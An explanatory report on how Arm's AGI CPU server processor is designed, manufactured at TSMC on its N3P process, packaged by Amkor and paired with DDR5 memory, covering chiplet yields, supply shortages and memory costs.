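# How Arm's AGI CPU is manufactured, built into servers and delivered

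## What the AGI CPU is and who takes part in making a server

The AGI CPU is a server processor from Arm Holdings, the British company whose chip designs are used in nearly every smartphone. Arm announced it on 24 March 2026, and it is the first finished chip the company has sold in more than 35 years of business. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people at almost everything. *ARM is selling entire processors for the first time*, a German report on the launch from heise online, says the processor has nothing to do with such a system.

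Arm depends on other companies to manufacture the chip, mount it on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. This is new for Arm because it used to earn its money differently.

### From licenses to finished chips

Arm's original product is a design for a processor core, the part of a chip that executes instructions. Customers such as Qualcomm and Samsung license the design for their own chips. They pay for the license, typically under a multi-year agreement, and then pay a royalty on every chip they ship. They are also responsible for everything physical, from finding a factory to holding unsold stock. Arm's customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips on these terms, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Arm (2026) reported in May that royalties brought in $2.61 billion of its $4.92 billion in revenue in the year to March 2026, and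 that licenses and related income made up the rest.

A server processor also needs circuitry that lets dozens of cores share caches, reach memory and pass data to one another. Arm's second step was to design more of this circuitry itself. A compute subsystem (CSS) is a larger block in which Arm has already joined the cores to much of the circuitry around them. Arm says in its annual report that it does this because complex chips have become harder to develop, which raises costs and lengthens design cycles. Microsoft used a CSS in the Cobalt 200, the processor behind some of the virtual machines it rents out on its Azure cloud. Nori (2026), in *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, identifies it as Neoverse CSS V3, part of Arm's Neoverse family of data center designs. Microsoft still had to turn the block into a complete chip and get that chip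 made.

In March 2026 Arm (2026) added a third option, buying the chip itself. Arm based the AGI CPU on Neoverse CSS V3, the same subsystem that Microsoft used, so it in effect finished its own half-finished product. The older options remain on sale, and in October Arm (2026) presented all three at the summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared designs for servers and racks.

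On launch day, Arm's chief financial officer, Jason Child, compared the three business models using a hypothetical $1,000 chip. Arm receives about $50 in royalties if the customer licenses a core design, and about $100 if the customer uses a compute subsystem. If Arm sells the chip itself, it receives the full $1,000 but has to pay for manufacturing out of that.

Child said the intended buyers are companies that lack either the staff or the wish to develop their own chip. These companies had few suppliers of Arm server processors to choose from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each designed one (Graviton, Axion and Cobalt), but as heise online noted, they use these only in their own data centers. Ampere Computing sold Arm server chips to anyone but remained a niche supplier, and it now belongs to SoftBank, Arm's parent company. Nvidia offers its Vera processor separately but concentrates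 on systems that combine it with Nvidia graphics chips.

Selling chips exposes Arm to risks that it largely avoided by licensing. It now has to commit money to manufacturing before it has sold the chips, and it can end up with too much stock or too little. It also competes with some of its licensees, and acknowledges in its annual report that these customers might reduce their dealings with it or look for other architectures. Child expects the chip business to add to licensing without displacing it. Arm's data center royalties have kept growing fast since the launch, but this is only weak evidence that licensees have accepted the move, because the royalties come from chips that customers chose to build years earlier.

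### The processor and its job

Arm offers the AGI CPU in versions with 136, 128 and 64 Neoverse V3 cores. All three have a base thermal design power (the heat a server's cooling must be able to remove) of 300 watts, so a server maker can plan for the same heat load whichever version the buyer picks. Each processor has 12 channels for DDR5 memory, the current standard type for servers, and 96 lanes of PCI Express, the connection used for accelerators, network cards and storage drives. A motherboard can carry one or two processors.

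Arm aims the chip at data centers that run AI agents. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and then carries it out in steps, such as searching files or running code. An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processor, does the model's heavy arithmetic. Ordinary software running on CPUs does much of the agent's other work. CPUs also have to keep the accelerators supplied with data so that they do not sit idle.

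The accelerator maker FuriosaAI demonstrated this division of labor at the October summit. In its system, the AGI CPU coordinated agents and ran their tools, while FuriosaAI's RNGD accelerators processed the incoming text and generated the replies. Arm, which sells CPUs, expects data centers to need more than four times today's CPU capacity for each gigawatt of power as agents spread.

### The chain from design to rack

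Arm designed the AGI CPU with Meta. It also had help from an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) partner, an outside firm that turns a chip design into something a factory can produce. During Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (July 2026), chief executive Rene Haas spoke of bringing some of that firm's work in-house over the next couple of years, but he did not name the firm.

The finished design goes to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). In Arm's launch release, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang called the company "the Arm AGI CPU manufacturer". TSMC forms many copies of the circuit on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It uses a 3-nanometer process named N3P, and each processor combines two pieces of silicon, or chiplets, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported in August.

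Packaging turns silicon from the wafer into a part that fits a server motherboard. A packaging firm cuts up the wafer and fixes the chiplets to a substrate, a small layered board that carries signals and power between the silicon and the motherboard. Testing weeds out defective parts. Foundries do some of this work, and specialist contractors do much of the rest. Arm did not say in its launch announcements who packages or tests the AGI CPU. In July, Haas listed substrates, test capacity, wafers and memory as things Arm has to secure.

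The processor does not contain the main memory a server needs, so somebody has to buy DDR5 modules from the memory industry and install them beside it. Using all 12 memory channels takes at least 12 modules per processor, so a rack of 60 processors, the number in Arm's air-cooled design, needs at least 720 modules to run at full memory speed. Child told investors at the launch that memory shortages, which limited customers' ability to deploy the chips, were a bigger challenge than finding customers.

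The motherboard connects the processor to memory, distributes power and carries the connectors for everything else. Server makers can design their own board or start from a reference server, a working design that Arm publishes for others to copy or adapt. Arm's main reference design has two separate computers, or nodes, in a single flat chassis. Each of its two processors has its own memory and connections, and together they have 272 cores, according to *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* by Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business. Awad also announced a plan to contribute the design to the Open Compute Project. At the launch, Supermicro showed its own board with two AGI CPUs.

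Two kinds of company build the servers. An original equipment manufacturer (OEM), such as Lenovo, sells servers under its own brand. An original design manufacturer (ODM), such as Quanta Computer of Taiwan, designs and builds machines for large buyers or for other brands to sell. The categories overlap. Quanta also has its own server business, QCT, and ServeTheHome's *Arm AGI CPU Launched Establishing Arm as a Silicon Provider* names QCT among the companies lined up to sell AGI CPU systems. Arm named ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro together as "lead OEMs and ODMs", without saying which were which, and promised broader availability of their systems in the second half of 2026.

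Finally, the servers go into a rack, a cabinet in which they share power and cooling. Arm's air-cooled design puts 30 of its two-processor servers in a 36-kilowatt rack, for a total of 60 processors and 8,160 cores. Supermicro offers a liquid-cooled rack with 336 processors and 45,696 cores. A buyer can order a complete rack like this one or design its own boards and racks, as Meta does.

### Supporters and suppliers

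Arm's launch release lists 53 organizations under the heading of ecosystem support. Some of them could fill the gaps in this chain, but being listed doesn't establish that they do. ASE, Amkor and STATS ChipPAC package chips, and Micron, Samsung and SK hynix make memory. Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek and Socionext help other companies develop custom chips, so any of them could in principle be the unnamed ASIC partner.

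None of that is evidence that a firm helps make this chip. Intel Foundry is also on the list, though it competes with TSMC for this kind of work. James Hamilton of Amazon used his supporting quote to praise Graviton, which Amazon designs for itself, and did not mention buying anything from Arm. Samsung's chief executive wrote of "new opportunities for deeper collaboration", which suggests that the work has yet to be agreed. TSMC is the exception, because Zhang stated its role outright. The list is also incomplete, since it leaves out Quanta, one of the four server partners that Arm names in the same release.

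### Meta and the other launch customers

Meta is the AGI CPU's co-developer and first customer. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it had never designed its own Arm processor. It has a family of custom accelerators, MTIA, and plans to run the AGI CPU alongside them. Meta (2026) said that its data centers were outgrowing traditional CPUs and that it would develop several generations of processors with Arm. Arm may sell the chip to anyone, and Meta committed to releasing its board and rack designs through the Open Compute Project so that other buyers could reuse them.

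Neither company has said in its announcement who did which part of the design. In a press release, Haas spoke of combining Arm's computing technology with Meta's infrastructure expertise. This suggests that Meta mainly contributed its knowledge of what a very large data center needs, but the inference rests on that one sentence.

Arm named eight more customers at the launch. Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions make AI accelerators or systems built on them. Accelerators need a host processor, and Rebellions has said it will combine its own with the AGI CPU in new high-density servers. OpenAI intends to use the AGI CPU in the layer of its infrastructure that coordinates large AI workloads. Cloudflare and F5 handle and protect internet traffic for other businesses, and SAP sells business software. SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier, is building data centers for AI inference, the running of trained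 models.

Arm gave no quantities by customer, so the length of this list is a poor guide to the number of chips involved. SK Telecom plans to use the AGI CPU with accelerators from Rebellions, so the list may count some of the same machines under both names. Arm added Verda, a cloud provider, in May, and in July Haas mentioned other, unnamed customers in the United States and China.

Arm's product page goes further and describes OpenAI, SK Telecom, SAP, Cloudflare, F5 and Cerebras as "already using" AGI CPU servers in their data centers. These are probably early units. Haas said in July that initial product had reached multiple customers, but Arm has put its first commercial deliveries after that, giving the date in fiscal quarters.

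### Arm's fiscal calendar

Arm's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so the first quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 30 June 2026 (Arm, 2026). Arm often writes fiscal 2027 as FYE27, for "fiscal year ending 2027".

The most important date for buyers is when commercial deliveries of the AGI CPU begin. In its November results, Arm expected the first deliveries in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That quarter runs from January to March 2027. Anyone who mistook it for the fourth quarter of calendar 2027 would expect the servers in October, nine months too late.

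Arm also mixes calendar and fiscal years. In the same results, it said purchase orders extended into calendar 2027 and gave its revenue goal for the chip across fiscal 2027 and 2028, a period that ends in March 2028. Most of that revenue should come in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 April 2027. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reports that Arm will then start reporting chip sales as a separate revenue line, beside licensing and royalties.

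## How TSMC makes the processor

To deliver AGI CPUs between January and March 2027, Arm needs wafers that TSMC started in the second half of 2026, because a 3nm wafer spends months in the factory. TSMC cannot start a wafer until engineers have turned the processor's design into patterns it can print.

### From code to masks

Arm built on its existing CSS V3 subsystem to start the project with Meta quickly, according to The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026). Steve Halter, who leads solutions engineering at Arm, estimated that this saved a year to 18 months in a podcast that Arm (2026) recorded on launch day. His team still had to add the parts the subsystem lacks, including the memory and PCI Express interfaces and the link between the two chiplets.

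At that point the design is still code that describes what the circuits should do. Physical design turns that code into a layout of the chip. Software first converts the code into logic gates from a library made for a specific TSMC process. Engineers then use software to place the gates on the die (the piece of silicon) and route the wires between them. They check that signals arrive on time, that every part gets enough power and that each shape follows TSMC's rules about what it can print. Fixing one problem tends to cause another, so a team repeats these steps many times. Halter said Arm had plenty of experience with cores and subsystems, but he had to add people who knew this "back-end work" and packaging.

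Because the library and the rules are specific to one process, another foundry cannot use the finished layout. On the July earnings call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Arm could not secure more supply when "a number of foundries" can make the chip. Samsung or Intel could make it only after Arm had repeated the physical design and paid for new masks, which would probably take a year or more.

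When the layout is ready, the engineers send it to TSMC, a step called tape-out. TSMC then makes the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A 3nm chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set costs tens of millions of dollars by industry estimates. If the first chips have a serious fault, the designers must correct the layout, replace some of the masks and wait months for new wafers.

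Arm seems to have avoided this. In March Halter called the chip "very healthy". In August Arm said at Hot Chips, an annual conference on new processors, that clock speed and the work done per clock cycle had both reached their production goals, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm's AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). These are Arm's own claims, but several customers had early units by then and would have noticed a serious fault.

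### The unnamed ASIC partner

Arm has said very little about its ASIC partner. The only evidence for one is an answer about profit margins on the July call, when an executive mentioned work that "maybe an ASIC itself helped us with", presumably meaning an ASIC company. Arm's transcript attributes the answer to Haas, but the speaker was probably Child, because he refers to his own prepared remarks about a coming financial update, and Child had made those remarks.

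Some ASIC companies do only the physical design, while others also order the masks and wafers, arrange packaging and testing, and sell the finished chips to their customer at a markup. Arm has not said how much of this work its partner does. If the partner orders the wafers, it would hold the account with TSMC, and Arm's priority for supply would depend partly on the partner's standing with TSMC.

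The partner's identity has not been disclosed, and none of the likely candidates claims the job in the statements that Arm collected for the launch. Socionext comes closest, calling the chip a sign of its "strong collaboration and trusted relationship with Arm". Synopsys praises the "extraordinary joint engineering behind it", but it mainly sells design software and ready-made circuits, so the phrase may refer only to those. Broadcom and Marvell describe their work with Arm in general terms. The partner could also be a company that gave Arm no statement.

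### What "3nm" and N3P mean

"3nm" is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology, and nothing important on the chip measures three nanometers. In TSMC's 3nm processes, neighboring transistor gates are roughly 45 to 50 nanometers apart, and the most tightly packed wires are a little over 20 nanometers apart. A smaller number means only that the process fits more transistors into the same area, or uses less power for the same work, than the previous generation.

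TSMC has several versions of 3nm. It brought the original, N3, into volume production at the end of 2022. N3 packs transistors densely but is hard to make, because it relies heavily on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the expensive printing method for the finest patterns, and some layers need two EUV exposures. A year later TSMC followed it with N3E, which gives up some density in return for fewer EUV steps and better yields. (Yield is the share of dies that work.)

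N3P, in volume production since late 2024, is a slightly shrunken version of N3E. By TSMC's figures, it runs about 5% faster than N3E at the same leakage, or uses 5% to 10% less power at the same speed, and fits about 4% more transistors into a given area. It keeps N3E's design rules, so chip designers can reuse circuits already proven in other customers' chips, which is useful to a company making its first chip.

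Arm said at Hot Chips that it chose N3P for its performance and because it was proven. ServeTheHome suspected that Arm either did not want to risk TSMC's newer 2nm process or could not get access to it. Timing alone may explain the choice. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. Arm had working processors by March 2026, so its engineers must have finished the layout before 2nm had any record in volume production.

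### Months in the factory

TSMC builds the chip in layers on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the mask's pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away, deposit new material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. TSMC forms the transistors first, then adds more than a dozen layers of metal wiring on top. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and spends part of its time waiting for a free machine.

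TSMC does not publish how long this takes for N3P. An old industry rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per mask layer. At that rate, a hypothetical process with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days, or roughly three to four months. Foundries can rush a few wafers through, but not a whole production run.

Packaging, final testing and shipping might add six weeks. For deliveries between January and March 2027, TSMC would have had to start the wafers between late July and late November 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, nearly all the silicon for the first commercial deliveries was finished or being made by early December, and a larger order placed now would not produce more chips before April.

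The last step on the line is wafer testing. A machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die, runs test patterns through it and records which dies work and which of their cores are faulty. Neither Arm nor TSMC has said who tests the AGI CPU's wafers. Eric Hayes, who runs operations at Arm, said in the podcast that his quality team audits the supply chain and checks each process for ways it could fail.

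### Two chiplets with 70 cores each

Each chiplet has 70 cores and more than 50 billion transistors. The cores are grouped in 35 pairs. A mesh, which is a grid of on-chip connections, links the pairs to each other, to the memory controllers and to the input and output circuits. Each chiplet runs six of the processor's 12 memory channels.

The two chiplets are identical. When a Reuters reporter said at the launch that they looked different in Arm's picture, Awad replied that "it's the same die", according to the transcript from Arm (2026). Arm therefore needs only one set of masks, and TSMC makes only one kind of wafer for it.

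This is an unusual design for a large server chip. Tom's Hardware points out that AMD, Intel and now Nvidia put the cores on some chiplets and the input and output circuits on others. Arm puts both on the same chiplet so that a core can reach the memory attached to it without going through another chiplet, and it quotes a memory delay of under 100 nanoseconds. The drawback is that Arm has to make the input and output circuits in 3nm silicon too. These circuits shrink very little from one generation to the next, which is why AMD makes them on an older, cheaper process. 3nm wafers are scarce, and Arm uses some of its share for circuits that gain little from them.

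A core sometimes needs data from memory attached to the other chiplet, so the link between the two has to be fast. Arm uses an industry standard for such links called UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express). Tom's Hardware describes 16 blocks of 16 lanes, with each lane carrying 32 gigabits per second. The total is about 1 terabyte per second in each direction, or 2 terabytes per second combined. ServeTheHome gives the same speed but mentions only two blocks, which would carry an eighth as much, so 16 is almost certainly right. The 12 memory channels deliver at most 845 gigabytes per second in total, so memory traffic alone cannot use the link's full capacity.

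Each chiplet's transistor count suggests an area of roughly 280 to 385 square millimeters, assuming it holds something like 130 to 180 million transistors per square millimeter, as chips on TSMC's 3nm processes typically do. ServeTheHome's account of the slides gives no die area. The slides will be free to everyone from mid-December, according to Hot Chips (2026).

### Why two small dies yield better than one large one

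Arm could perhaps have put everything on a single die twice that size. That die would have been close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimeters, and Arm would have thrown away much more silicon.

Dust and small process errors leave defects scattered across every wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With an illustrative D of 0.1 per square centimeter, a die of 3.5 square centimeters has about a 70% chance of having no defects, and a die of 7 square centimeters has about a 50% chance.

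Now suppose that a wafer has room for 100 large dies or 200 small ones. The large dies give 50 good processors. Of the small dies about 140 are good, which makes 70 processors, or 40% more from the same wafer. (Small dies also waste less space around the wafer's curved edge.)

The gain depends entirely on testing the dies before joining them. If Arm paired small dies without testing them, both would be good only about 50% of the time (70% of 70%), so the yield would be no better than with one large die. Wafer testing lets Arm discard a bad die without also discarding a good one. However, the link takes up some area on each die, and there is a new risk of failure when the packaging firm joins the two.

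### Spare cores

The calculation above assumes that any defect makes a chiplet unusable, but cores take up much of each chiplet, and Arm can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chiplet with the remaining ones. The top version of the processor has 136 cores, although its two chiplets contain 140. Digital Citizen's *Arm AGI CPU Packs 136 Neoverse V3 Cores* and Notebookcheck both report that Arm disables four cores to improve yields.

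An example shows how much this could help. Its failure rates are invented, because neither Arm nor TSMC publishes real ones, and it assumes that cores fail independently.

| Chance that a core fails | Dies with all 70 cores good | Dies with at least 68 good | Dies with at least 64 good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 12% | 65% | over 99% |

If 1% of cores failed and Arm required every core on a die to work, it would lose about half its dies. Allowing two failed cores per die would save nearly all of those. At a 3% failure rate, a third of the dies would have more than two failed cores, but almost every die could still be used in a 128-core processor. Spare cores can't compensate for a defect in a memory controller, the link or any other part that has no duplicate, so real yields would be lower than these figures.

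The example assumes that Arm uses 68 cores from each chiplet. This is the natural reading of the numbers, but neither Digital Citizen nor Notebookcheck says how the four disabled cores are divided. Arm could also reach 136 by pairing a chiplet with all 70 cores working with one that has 66. ServeTheHome gives a total of 144 cores in hardware, which conflicts with the 70 per chiplet in the same article. It published that article live from the talk, with a warning about typos. Tom's Hardware describes the mesh on each chiplet as an 8-by-9 grid, which has 72 crossing points, or 144 across both chiplets, so someone may have counted those as cores.

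Arm's executives have added to the confusion. In July, Haas called the AGI CPU "a 128-core based design", although Arm had announced it four months earlier with up to 136 cores. He was answering an analyst who had asked whether the chips were mostly 128-core, so he may have been repeating the analyst's number. But Awad had also spoken, unprompted, of a "128 core device" on launch day. Perhaps Arm expects the 128-core version to be the main seller. That would be a cautious plan for a first product, because it leaves six spare cores on each die instead of two. Arm has not explained the remarks, and it still listed all three versions in August.

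Arm probably sells the 64-core version to serve buyers who care most about the speed of a single task, not only to use defective dies. ServeTheHome reports that this version normally runs at 3.5 gigahertz, against 3.2 for the larger versions. It has the same 300-watt limit but half as many cores, so each core can use more power.

### Competition for 3nm wafers

TSMC cannot make as many 3nm wafers as its customers want. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that capacity was still short at 3nm, at 2nm and in CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method. Awad described the AGI CPU's package as a standard one, so Arm does not have to compete for CoWoS capacity.

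Chen's supply chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, had recently obtained more 3nm wafers for AI chips. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that the 3nm process is also used for cars, smaller connected devices and the base layer of the high-speed memory stacks in AI accelerators.

When Arm only licensed designs, it had little reason to care which of these companies got the wafers. Now it is in "direct competition for wafer and memory capacity", according to *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion* (Wang, 2026). Some of its rivals for wafers are also its licensees, including Amazon, whose Graviton processors come from Annapurna.

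Arm's needs are small by TSMC's standards. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its 3nm process brought in 33% of wafer revenue, more than any other process. That puts 3nm revenue for the quarter at up to $15 billion. Arm says it has secured enough supply for $1 billion in chip sales over two fiscal years. Even if all of that money went to TSMC for wafers, which it will not, it would equal about 7% of one quarter's 3nm revenue.

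Arya's question about the extra supply is therefore fair. Haas answered that the market was tight for everything a chip needs, and that other companies were struggling to find even $50 million of additional supply. He added that CPU makers with their own factories could not meet demand either. His answer is plausible, though he did not say which shortage limits Arm the most. TSMC can fit in a small order more easily, but a newcomer has less bargaining power than Apple or Nvidia.

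TSMC's statements support Haas on the general shortage. In October the company said that demand still exceeded supply, even after accounting for customers' finances and the power available to data centers, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC benefits from saying this because a shortage supports its prices, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment this year, and it sent staff to American data center sites to check that customers were really building. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, listed CPUs for AI agents among the new sources of demand, a market that Arm is targeting and that AMD and Intel are also pursuing.

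TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, and puts the money into the next process. In April, Wei said that TSMC would expand 3nm capacity anyway, and by October the program had grown to four fabs (chip factories).

| New 3nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
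| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

In April, Focus Taiwan reported an Arizona start in the second half of 2027. The date has since become more precise, and Wei described it as slightly ahead of plan. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to 3nm work and trying to get more wafers out of its existing lines. Conversion is quicker because the buildings and many of the machines are already there.

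Most of the new capacity will come late for Arm. A fab that starts volume production in the spring of 2027 delivers its first finished wafers in the summer or autumn and then needs time to reach full output. Child told investors in July that he expected supply to remain tight through 2027 and to expand substantially in 2028 and 2029, which fits TSMC's schedule.

Neither company has said which fab makes the AGI CPU. The dates in the table rule out Arizona and Japan for the first commercial deliveries, so those chips almost certainly come from Taiwan, most likely from Tainan, where TSMC has concentrated its 3nm production. Even if TSMC gave Arm capacity at the Arizona fab from its first day, finished wafers would not come out until about the end of 2027.

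## Packaging, testing and memory

A packaging firm turns the working chiplets on TSMC's wafers into processors. The server maker or its customer then has to obtain memory modules for each processor, and at late-2026 prices the modules probably cost more than the processor.

### Cutting, joining and final test

In the usual process for a server chip, the packaging firm grinds the wafer thin and saws it into dies. A machine picks out the dies that passed wafer testing and places them face down on the substrate. An AGI CPU needs two dies, side by side. Heat melts tiny solder bumps on the dies, and the solder bonds to copper pads on the substrate. The firm fills the gap under the dies with resin so that the bumps do not crack as the package warms and cools. It then fits a metal lid to spread the heat.

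Arm has said little about its packaging method beyond Awad's remark that the package is a standard one. The UCIe link between the chiplets supports that remark. In the version of UCIe for standard packages, the wires between dies run through the substrate in blocks of 16 lanes. In the version for advanced packages such as CoWoS, they run through an extra piece of silicon, where they can be much finer, and a block usually has 64 lanes. The AGI CPU's link has 16-lane blocks, so its chiplets almost certainly sit directly on an ordinary substrate. The coarser wiring takes up more of each die's edge.

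Some faults appear only after assembly, so the processor is tested again. This is the first chance to check the link between the two chiplets. Server chips usually also run for a time at raised temperature and voltage, so that weak parts fail before they reach a customer. Many chip companies also boot an operating system on every unit. The results help determine which version a processor can be sold as. A failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes two good chiplets and a substrate.

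### Amkor and the other candidates

The day after the launch, Awad told reporters that Amkor is Arm's partner for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT), which covers packaging and testing, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, wrote in a partner statement published by Arm that Amkor "co-developed innovative packaging and test solutions" for the processor. Amkor is therefore the second company, after TSMC, with a clearly stated part in making the chip.

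The evidence for the other three companies is much weaker. Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, says it "helps ensure the platform meets the stringent standards customers demand". This suggests that the AGI CPU is tested on Advantest machines, though the company does not say so directly. ASE calls the processor "an important catalyst" for the industry, and STATS ChipPAC writes in general terms about supporting innovation, but neither mentions working on it. Either company could serve as a second source if Amkor ran short of capacity, but there is no evidence that Arm has arranged this.

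Amkor also has much larger customers. In July, Nvidia signed a multi-year, $1.5 billion agreement with Amkor to develop packaging and testing in the United States, according to Packaging Insights' *Nvidia and Amkor strike $1.5B US semiconductor packaging deal*. That is more than the value of all the AGI CPUs for which Arm had secured manufacturing capacity at the time. The agreement pays for new American capacity, so it won't necessarily reduce the capacity available to Arm. But if Amkor runs short of engineers or machines, it has more reason to prioritize larger customers such as Nvidia.

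### Substrates and test machines

The contacts on a modern die are roughly a tenth of a millimeter apart, while those on a server motherboard are close to a millimeter apart. The substrate connects the two. It has alternating layers of copper wiring and insulating film on a core of resin and glass cloth. A processor with 12 memory channels and 96 PCI Express lanes has thousands of connections, so it needs a large substrate with many layers. Large substrates are harder to make in volume because fewer fit on each production panel and each is more likely to contain a flaw.

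AI accelerators also need large substrates, and their makers are buying far more than they did a few years ago. Suppliers cannot increase production quickly, partly because a few companies control the materials. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes nearly all the insulating film, and another Japanese company, Nitto Boseki, makes most of the glass cloth that best resists warping.

The same boom is also straining test capacity. A chip with more than 100 billion transistors, like the AGI CPU, occupies a test machine for longer than a phone chip does. Accelerator makers also test their products at several stages, because one bad part can ruin a costly package.

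Haas named both shortages on Arm's July call but gave no figures for either. He spoke of "test capacity" in one answer and "test equipment" in another, which suggests that the machines themselves are hard to get. Some independent support comes from the memory industry. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a Taiwanese news report by 蘇 (2026), cites a finding by the market research firm TrendForce that packaging and test capacity is one of the constraints on server memory in the fourth quarter. Memory makers use different production lines from Amkor's, but they buy test machines from some of the same suppliers, including Advantest.

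Arm can deliver only as many processors as its scarcest part allows. If it had wafers for 100,000 processors but substrates for only 80,000, it could deliver 80,000. It could store the spare chiplets, because bare dies keep well, but it would have paid for them months before it could sell them.

### The memory a server needs

The AGI CPU works only with DDR5 memory. Awad repeated this when a reporter asked whether it could also use LPDDR5X, the low-power memory that Nvidia pairs with its Vera processor. Servers use DDR5 on registered modules (RDIMMs), small circuit boards that hold the memory chips (DRAM) and a few helper chips that relay signals and regulate power. Most AMD and Intel servers also use RDIMMs, so Arm's customers buy memory in the same market as nearly all other server buyers.

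A server with two AGI CPUs has 24 memory channels and needs at least 24 modules to fill them. A board can also carry two modules per channel, but this lowers the top memory speed from DDR5-8800 to DDR5-6400, according to ServeTheHome. To reach the maximum of 6 terabytes per processor, a buyer would need 24 modules of 256 gigabytes for each chip, which means two per channel at the lower speed.

Even buyers who use one module per channel may not get the full speed at first. In August, Tom's Hardware noted that DDR5-8800 modules were not yet on sale. With DDR5-6400 modules in all 12 channels, memory bandwidth would be 614 gigabytes per second, 27% below the 845 that Arm advertises.

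### What the memory costs

The example below assumes one 64-gigabyte memory module per channel, which gives each processor 768 gigabytes, or 5.6 gigabytes for each of its 136 cores. This is an ordinary amount, since cloud companies commonly offer about 4 gigabytes per virtual core in their general-purpose machines.

Large buyers agree contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. The contract price of a 64-gigabyte RDIMM was $450 in the last quarter of 2025 and had passed $900 by February, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 From Q4 2025* (2026). The first-quarter price settled at $927, and Counterpoint Research then forecast about $1,500 for the third quarter. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese news brief, repeated that forecast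 on 1 December. Together, the two forecasts imply a price of $1,650 to $1,725 in late 2026, and the example uses $1,700.

This may be too low. A second estimate applies TrendForce's quarterly forecasts to the same $927. I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gives TrendForce's forecast of a 58% to 63% price rise in the second quarter, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecasts a further 13% to 18% in the third. Including the fourth-quarter rise, the price comes to between $1,820 and $2,050. These forecasts cover all kinds of ordinary DRAM, so they are only a rough guide to the price of server modules.

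| Price of a 64 GB module | One server (24 modules) | Rack of 60 processors (720 modules) |
|---|---|---|
| $450 (contract, late 2025) | $10,800 | $324,000 |
| $927 (contract, early 2026) | $22,248 | $667,440 |
| $1,700 (estimate, late 2026) | $40,800 | $1,224,000 |
| $2,050 (high estimate, late 2026) | $49,200 | $1,476,000 |

At $1,700 a module, the memory for one processor costs $20,400. Arm has not published a price for the AGI CPU. The largest AMD and Intel server processors list for well over $10,000, and big customers pay less than list price. Unless Arm charges much more than its rivals, its customers will spend more on memory than on Arm's chip.

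Larger modules cost more per gigabyte. In February, a 128-gigabyte module cost $2,100 to $2,400 on contract, about two and a half times as much as a 64-gigabyte one, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). That premium has since narrowed. Even without it, the memory for a rack of 60 processors with 128-gigabyte modules would cost $2.4 million.

Buyers without a contract pay far more. GMT8 Press put the February spot price (the price for immediate delivery) of a 64-gigabyte module at $2,200 to $2,500, well over twice the contract price. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found 512 gigabytes of registered DDR5 on sale at retail in September for about $23,800. At that rate, the memory in the example would cost $71,400 per server and $2.1 million per rack. These figures are best read as an upper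 limit, since no sensible buyer would fill a rack at retail prices.

### Memory since March

When Child said in March that memory was a bigger problem for Arm than demand, the contract price of server modules had just doubled in one quarter. By the estimate above, the price has risen by more than 80% since then.

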